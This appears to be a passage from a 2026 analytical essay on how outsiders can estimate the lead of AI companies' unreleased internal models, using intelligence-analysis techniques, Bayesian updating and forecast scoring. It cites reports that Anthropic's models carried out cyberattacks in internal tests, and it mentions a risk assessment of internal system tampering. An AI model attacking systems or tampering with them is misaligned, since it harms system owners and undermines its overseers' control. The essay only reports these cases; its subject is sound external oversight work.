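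Scientists' behaviour can reveal a secret project too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. Such surveillance would be intrusive, and ordinary outsiders can't do it, but they can track publications and job advertisements. Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had published freely until then. AI companies have kept many of their methods secret for years, so a gap in their publications reveals less. Job advertisements may show, for example, that a company is planning more cybersecurity work, but not whether it already has a model that needs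 it.

Companies have legal reasons to be accurate in financial filings, but in a stock-market prospectus, lawyers also list many risks that may never occur. A warning like Anthropic's, that it might soon reach its own threshold for much faster AI research, is therefore weaker evidence than a reported figure.

Filings are also slow. Companies listed in the United States have 40 or 45 days after the end of most quarters to publish their results, so a report published after 45 days covers spending that is between six weeks and about four and a half months old. Filings may also combine salaries and model training costs under "research and development". If companies listed training costs separately, outsiders could better estimate the size of the effort, but they would still need other evidence to learn what it produced.

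### Human sources

An employee who has used an internal model can report its abilities, when staff received it and how much computing it used. No other single method can provide all of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as ways to look for secret AI projects, and considers them feasible within a year. Data centres also depend on many people outside the research team, including cooling technicians. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats interviews only as a supplement to other evidence.

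The wartime record supports that caution. Ruggles and Brodie describe how, before the work on serial numbers, Allied analysts had so many contradictory reports from agents and prisoners that they could find support for any estimate of a factory's output. The analysts ended up choosing the figure that seemed reasonable to them. More sources would not have helped much without a way to tell which ones were right.

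Human sources may become more important as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation. Forging a screenshot of a secret model's test scores is already easy, but a journalist who knows where a source works can at least ask follow-up questions.

The most useful questions to ask employees have answers that outsiders can check later, such as when a model was first used internally or how it scored on a public benchmark. If the company eventually publishes the date or score, outsiders learn how much to trust that source next time. Employees would need legal protection to answer such questions, and existing whistleblower laws mostly cover serious dangers rather than ordinary facts about a model.

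### Traces in public software

Companies often test models on websites, in apps or with business customers before releasing them, and people sometimes notice an unfamiliar name. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on a public website where users compare answers from anonymous models. It was unusually good, and many people guessed that OpenAI had made it. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that it had tested versions of the model on the site. In April 2025, a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. About ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and Quasar Alpha turned out to be an early version of it.

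These traces were unusually good evidence of ability because people could try the models themselves. A name found in an app's code is much weaker evidence, because it may belong to a small update or a cancelled project, or may be a placeholder.

Both traces gave the public roughly two weeks' warning or less. Outside testers had received GPT-4o in early March 2024, almost two months before the anonymous version appeared, so a trace can appear well after a company first has the model. Traces also appear mostly when a company is preparing a release, so a model meant only for employees, such as Model 2, would not normally show up in a customer's app. Traces are therefore good for predicting the next release but can make the capability gap look smaller than it is.

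To estimate how reliable traces are, someone would have to record every unfamiliar name on the day it appeared, then count how many led to a release and how long each one took.

### Warning lists

Intelligence agencies also list events they would expect to see before an attack, such as troops moving to a border or officers' leave being cancelled. Choosing these signs in advance makes it harder for analysts to explain them away later.

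A bad list of warning signs can be worse than no list. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack and ordered their spies to look for signs of one. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later revealed the instructions. They included counting lighted windows in government buildings at night and watching for changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Officers reported alarming signs even when they did not believe an attack was coming, which reinforced their leaders' fears.

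Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence service was convinced that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. Egypt didn't have them, so analysts dismissed the troops gathering along the Suez Canal as an exercise. Egypt attacked on 6 October. The aircraft had been a reasonable sign to look for, but Egypt's president had decided on a limited war that didn't require them.

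For AI companies, a list of warning signs might include new limits on customers' use, a sudden halt in publications, unusual security measures, and a mathematical result that no public model can match. Each sign needs a clear definition and an estimate of how often it occurs when nothing special is happening. Suppose a list has 20 independent signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary month. At least one will appear in 88% of ordinary months, but five or more will appear in only about 4%, so an observer who wants few false alarms should wait for five. In practice the signs would not be independent, because a chip shortage could cause several at once. Observers should review the list regularly, since a company might change its plans as Egypt did.

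### Do structured methods improve judgment?

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, proposed a method of interpreting evidence that makes analysts consider more than their favourite explanation. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, they list every plausible explanation and every item of evidence, then mark whether each item fits each explanation. They reject the explanations that conflict with the most evidence, instead of choosing the one with the most support. The method also helps them notice evidence that fits every explanation, such as the tubes in Iraq, and so doesn't help them choose between explanations.

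The table applies the method to an invented AI company that hasn't released a major model for six months.

| Evidence | It is keeping a strong model inside | Its last training run failed | It moved chips from training to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its data centres are growing | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It has released only small updates | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It raises customers' usage limits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
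| It publishes a proof that no public model can match | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

Growing data centres and small updates don't help to choose between the explanations, although they might have seemed suspicious on their own. Each explanation conflicts with one item, so counting conflicts gives a three-way tie. The tie is misleading because the proof is much stronger evidence than the usage limits, which the company could have raised for many reasons. Analysts therefore also need each item's likelihood ratio, which the marks in the table don't record.

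Experiments on Heuer's method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Paul Lehner and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the method stopped people from favouring evidence for what they already believed. The method reduced this bias in professionals with no experience of intelligence analysis, but not significantly in those with experience. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the version taught to British analysts and found no significant reduction in bias.

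*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested 50 analysts on a problem with a known correct probability for each hypothesis. Those trained in Heuer's method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. A simple calculation worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% across all the possible explanations, and then averaging the analysts' answers, cut the average error by 61%. The artificial problem supplied all the necessary numbers, whereas outsiders who study AI companies have to guess most of them. Writing down rival explanations is still a quick way to notice one that has been forgotten, but putting them in a table gives little reason to trust the conclusion more.

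Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that analysts could agree on a word and mean different odds by it. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He later proposed fixed meanings for such words, in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6.

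Readers don't reliably adopt these meanings unless they see the numbers. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements that used the official American scale for probability words. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time. When the numerical range appeared next to the words, this rose to 66%. A link to the full scale made little difference.

Using a fixed set of words instead of numerical probabilities also loses information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, 2018) rounded the probabilities in 888,328 forecasts of world events to the categories that analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. The obvious improvement is to ask AI companies for numerical probabilities. Anthropic told METR it was "plausible" that AI had more than doubled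 the pace of its research, but "plausible" could mean a 10% or a 50% chance. An outsider who writes that a company "may well" be four months ahead creates the same problem.

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against the prevailing view. Experiments suggest that appointed critics can help. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups which assigned someone to attack their proposals made better recommendations in a business exercise than groups that sought agreement. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues' *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than one playing a role. Neither experiment measured whether groups estimated a hidden quantity more accurately.

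People who sincerely disagree about AI companies are easy to find. An outsider could show a draft estimate to one person who expects a gap of a few weeks and another who expects a year, and ask both to criticise it. Both are necessary, because a critic from only one side can make the estimate worse, as Team B did.

### What each source of evidence can reveal

Heuer's tables, Kent's scale and appointed critics can only improve how analysts use evidence they already have. The ratings below therefore cover the methods that supply evidence, and assume the access that outsiders have today.

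| Method | Ability of the best internal model | Timing | Scale of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and dates | None | Fair: a date in a model's name may set a minimum delay | Potentially good for chips, none for models |
| Satellite and thermal images | None | Poor: they can date a building but not a model | Good for large sites, to within about a factor of two |
| Chip purchases | Poor | Poor | Good for most American companies, poor where buyers smuggle or rent chips |
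| Hiring and publications | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Financial filings | Poor, apart from occasional warnings | Fair, but up to four and a half months late | Good for total spending |
| Human sources | Fair, and good if they provide test scores | Good if they know when staff first used the model | Fair |
| Traces in public software | Good if people can try the model, otherwise poor | Good for the next release, none for models kept inside | None |
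| Warning lists | Poor | Fair if the signs are rare in ordinary months | Poor |

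## How can an outsider build and test an estimate?

An outsider can estimate the capability gap in five steps. Writing each one down lets someone else repeat the work and find the mistakes.

1. Fix the company, the date, the field and the measure.
2. Choose a middle value and a range for the release delay from past models, and stretch the upper end to allow for models that companies never release.
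3. Multiply the delay by the current rate of progress to get a lead in points.
4. Adjust the result for other evidence, giving each item only as much weight as it deserves.
5. State a range and its probability, and name in advance the published figure that will decide whether the range was right.

The first step matters because even "the public" can be ambiguous. Anthropic released Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped three days later, after a US export-control directive. Until access returned, the best Claude model the public could use was an older one, so the gap was larger than the release dates suggest. On 24 July Anthropic described Fable 5 as its most capable general-access model, so access had probably returned by then. An estimate for mid-July should name the model it uses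 for comparison.

The third step needs a rate of progress, which is also uncertain. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the one for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the one for other models. But several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. An outsider can run the calculation with both a slow rate and a fast rate, and give each a probability.

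### Adjusting for evidence

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's best internal model is more than three months ahead of its products. A newspaper then reports that staff are using a much stronger unreleased model. The outsider guesses that such a story had a 60% chance of appearing if the lead is that long, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by 4 gives odds of 1, which is a 50% chance.

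These numbers are invented, but stating them gives critics something specific to dispute. For example, someone who thinks journalists would run such a story 30% of the time anyway would use a ratio of 2 and get 33%.

Some evidence that looks relevant has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report is an example, partly because, as METR pointed out, it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. If employees would answer much the same way whether or not AI was close to automating their work, their answers can barely change the odds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that none of the internal models it studied was significantly more capable than the best model publicly documented as of 19 May. But Anthropic had by then documented Mythos Preview without releasing it, so the finding was compatible with a large gap between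 internal and released models.

### When two reports are really one

Suppose a second newspaper now carries the same story. Its likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the second story is once the first has appeared:

combined ratio = ratio of the first report × ratio of the second, given the first

If the second newspaper copied the first, it would have done so whether or not the story was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. An outsider who treats the two stories as independent multiplies by 4 twice and gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A third story, also copied, would raise that figure to 94%, although neither copy adds evidence. If the second reporter had also spoken to one new employee, a ratio of perhaps 1.5 would be fair, and the probability would rise to 60%.

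The news coverage of Model 2 shows how this happens. SiliconANGLE published an article about Anthropic's risk report on 14 August. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) followed three days later and credits SiliconANGLE, so both articles go back to one source, Anthropic.

Outlets don't always credit each other, but shared mistakes can reveal copying. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic disclosed in June that its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, but SiliconANGLE's own article about that disclosure is from 31 July. SC Media also gives June. Two reporters who had each read Anthropic's announcement would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

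Retelling can also introduce new claims. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason Anthropic would not release Model 2. But Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. A reader who took the summary as independent evidence might conclude that Anthropic was holding back a dangerously strong model and overestimate its lead.

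### An estimate for 15 July 2026

Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, so an outsider can use it to test the procedure on a past date. The task is to estimate how many AECI points Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of Mythos 5 on that day, using only what was public at the time. This excludes the August report, the system card for Claude Opus 5 (24 July), METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace (November) and Kaplan's charts (December).

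| Input | Value | Public since |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Mythos 5 | 161.3 (95% interval: 157.3 to 165.4) | 9 June 2026 |
| Score of Mythos Preview | 158.9 (95% interval: 156.2 to 162.8) | 9 June 2026 |
| Slow pace | 15.5 points a year, or 1.3 a month | 7 April 2026 |
| Fast pace | 28.8 points a year, or 2.4 a month | 7 April 2026 |
| Release delay | 2 months (80% range: 20 days to 6 months) | Releases up to June 2026 |

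The scores come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. A page jc-aiwiki saved on 10 June gives the same score for Mythos 5, so Anthropic did not change the figure afterwards. The range for the delay is a judgment based on past releases. Its lower end is slightly longer than the shortest testing periods, and its upper end allows for cases like GPT-4 and for models that are never released.

By 15 July Mythos 5 had been out for 36 days, which gave Anthropic extra time to develop a better model. But new models arrive at intervals, and Anthropic had announced its last two record-setting models 63 days apart. At that rate, its newest internal model would be about a month old on an average day. The extra 36 days and the model's age roughly cancel, so the expected lead is the pace multiplied by the delay.

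An outsider choosing between the two rates can start by giving each a 50% chance. Over 63 days, the score would rise by 2.7 points at the slow pace and 5.0 at the fast pace. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview. If the errors in the two scores are independent, this gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the observed result is only 1.6 times as probable at the slow pace as at the fast one. That raises the probability of the slow pace from 50% to 61%. Anthropic drew a firmer conclusion from the same scores. It considered them inconsistent with compounding acceleration, and thought that Mythos Preview had shifted the old trend line upwards without making it steeper.

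Two other pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". Anthropic had given METR some of its own information, so the check was not fully independent, and a ratio of 1.2 in favour of the slow pace seems reasonable. On 8 July, Kwa (2026) analysed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. Higher output per researcher need not speed up model progress by as much, so this evidence also gets a ratio of only 1.2, in favour of the fast pace. Kwa's analysis depends on Anthropic's statement, so the two count as one item.

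The two ratios cancel, which leaves a 61% chance of the slow pace and a 39% chance of the fast one. The average pace is about 1.7 points a month, so with a two-month delay the estimated lead is 3.4 points.

The delay is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the pace by a factor of about 1.4. The formula for independent errors, used earlier for computing power, combines these into a factor of 3.15. The estimate is therefore 3.4 points, with an 80% range of 1.1 to 10.7.

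### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. That is barely within the estimated range, and the central estimate was more than twice as high. The estimated lead in time was two months, while thezvi converted the disclosed lead into about one month.

Measurement error could account for the difference. If Model 2's true lead was 3.4 points and its score was about as uncertain as Mythos 5's, Anthropic would still have measured a lead of 1.5 points or less about a quarter of the time. The index also changes whenever Anthropic adds data. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5, a change larger than Model 2's measured lead. The forecast should have included this error and some chance that Anthropic had nothing better than Mythos 5. The range would then have started slightly below zero.

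The estimate may also have done well partly by luck. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the old rate almost matches the fast pace. If that rate already applied in July, the evidence from June moved the estimate towards the wrong pace. At the fast pace, a lead of 1.5 points is less than three weeks of progress, so the two-month delay was also about three times too long for this case. Underestimating the pace partly offset overestimating the delay. Forecasters should therefore check each input separately when the facts come out, because the final answer can be close even when both inputs are wrong.

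The same estimate looks too low on CoBench, where models diagnose past engineering problems from a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages. Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points would equal 5.1 index points at the steepness of 0.1 assumed earlier. An outsider who picked the test after seeing the results could have called the July estimate either too high or too low.

CoBench isn't a perfect measure of usefulness for research either. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short.

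Even a careful reconstruction can't remove hindsight. Anyone who repeats the July test already knows the answer and may favour inputs that lead to it. A one-month delay at the slow pace gives 1.3 points, which is almost exactly right, and both choices would be easy to justify afterwards. The choice of date also depends on hindsight, since the test is possible only because Anthropic decided to publish Model 2's score. Only a forecast published before the disclosure can avoid these problems.

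### Scoring a series of estimates

A forecaster can't tell from one result whether the procedure is accurate. They need a series, including yes-or-no questions, which they can grade with the Brier score (the average squared error). They can turn the July estimate into such questions if its errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

| Question about Model 2's lead | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
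|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 point? | 91% | Yes | 0.01 |
| More than 3 points? | 56% | No | 0.31 |
| More than 5 points? | 33% | No | 0.11 |

The average is 0.14, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. But all three outcomes depend on the same disclosed number, so they count as only one test.

An outsider can grade ranges by coverage, the share that contain the true answer. For 80% ranges, coverage should be close to 80% in the long run. Ten forecasts are too few to check this, because someone whose ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right. With 40 forecasts, the chance of that person getting at least 32 right is below 1%. At one forecast per Anthropic risk report, reaching 40 would take at least ten years. Covering more companies, and forecasting dates as well as scores, would speed this up.

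Coverage alone also rewards ranges that are too wide to be useful. A range from zero to 100 points would almost always contain the answer. The interval score corrects this by charging for width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the answer

The distance is zero if the answer lies inside the range, and α is the probability the forecaster assigns to answers outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. Lower scores are better. The July range was 9.6 points wide and contained the answer, so it scores 9.6. A range from 2 to 5 points would have missed by half a point and scored 3 + 10 × 0.5, or 8. The narrower range gets the better score even though it missed, whereas coverage would count only the wider range as a success.

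An outsider should also compare the procedure's accuracy with that of a simpler rule, such as always predicting that the next lead will equal the last one disclosed. If the procedure isn't more accurate over a few years, its five steps and several likelihood ratios aren't worth the effort.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites already keep dated records and settle questions by published rules, but they can handle releases much more easily than internal models. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) drew 393 forecasters and resolved "Yes" on 8 August 2025, the day after the release. Only 16 people forecast the release of GPT-6 on Metaculus, with a middle date of 9 March 2027 and a range starting on 26 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, before the range began.

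A question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) about an event inside a company resolved "No" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025. When outsiders depend on the companies for information, "No" can mean either that the event didn't happen or that nobody outside heard about it.

*When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, a question on the betting site Manifold, addressed internal dates more directly. Bettors predicted when Anthropic would first train a model that the company said qualified for ASL-3, a level in its safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. At one point they gave a 49% chance to dates before the end of 2024 and a further 30% to the first quarter of 2025. The question would be settled by Anthropic's first clear public disclosure, or voided if the company adopted a policy against disclosing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with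 ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model required them, so it is debatable whether this was a clear disclosure.

Bettors on another Manifold question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, disagreed about when an AI counts as having an ability. One thought it was fair to test a new model on the most recent contest, provided the model had not seen the problems. The same issue arises for the capability gap, because a company may have a model that could pass a test months before anyone gives it the test.

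Prices on betting markets might also be an indicator. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew reports that companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. If employees bet anyway, a sudden change in the odds could reveal a release date before the company announces it. But a false rumour can also move the odds, and a bet on a release date reveals little about how strong the model is.

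A better question would be about a fact that the company can publish later without revealing its methods. For example, forecasters could predict the date when most of Anthropic's technical staff first had access to its next flagship model, according to the company's first public statement within a year of release. If Anthropic published no date, the question would be void. Companies may be more willing to disclose a short gap between internal access and release than a long one, so forecasters should report the number of void questions along with their scores.
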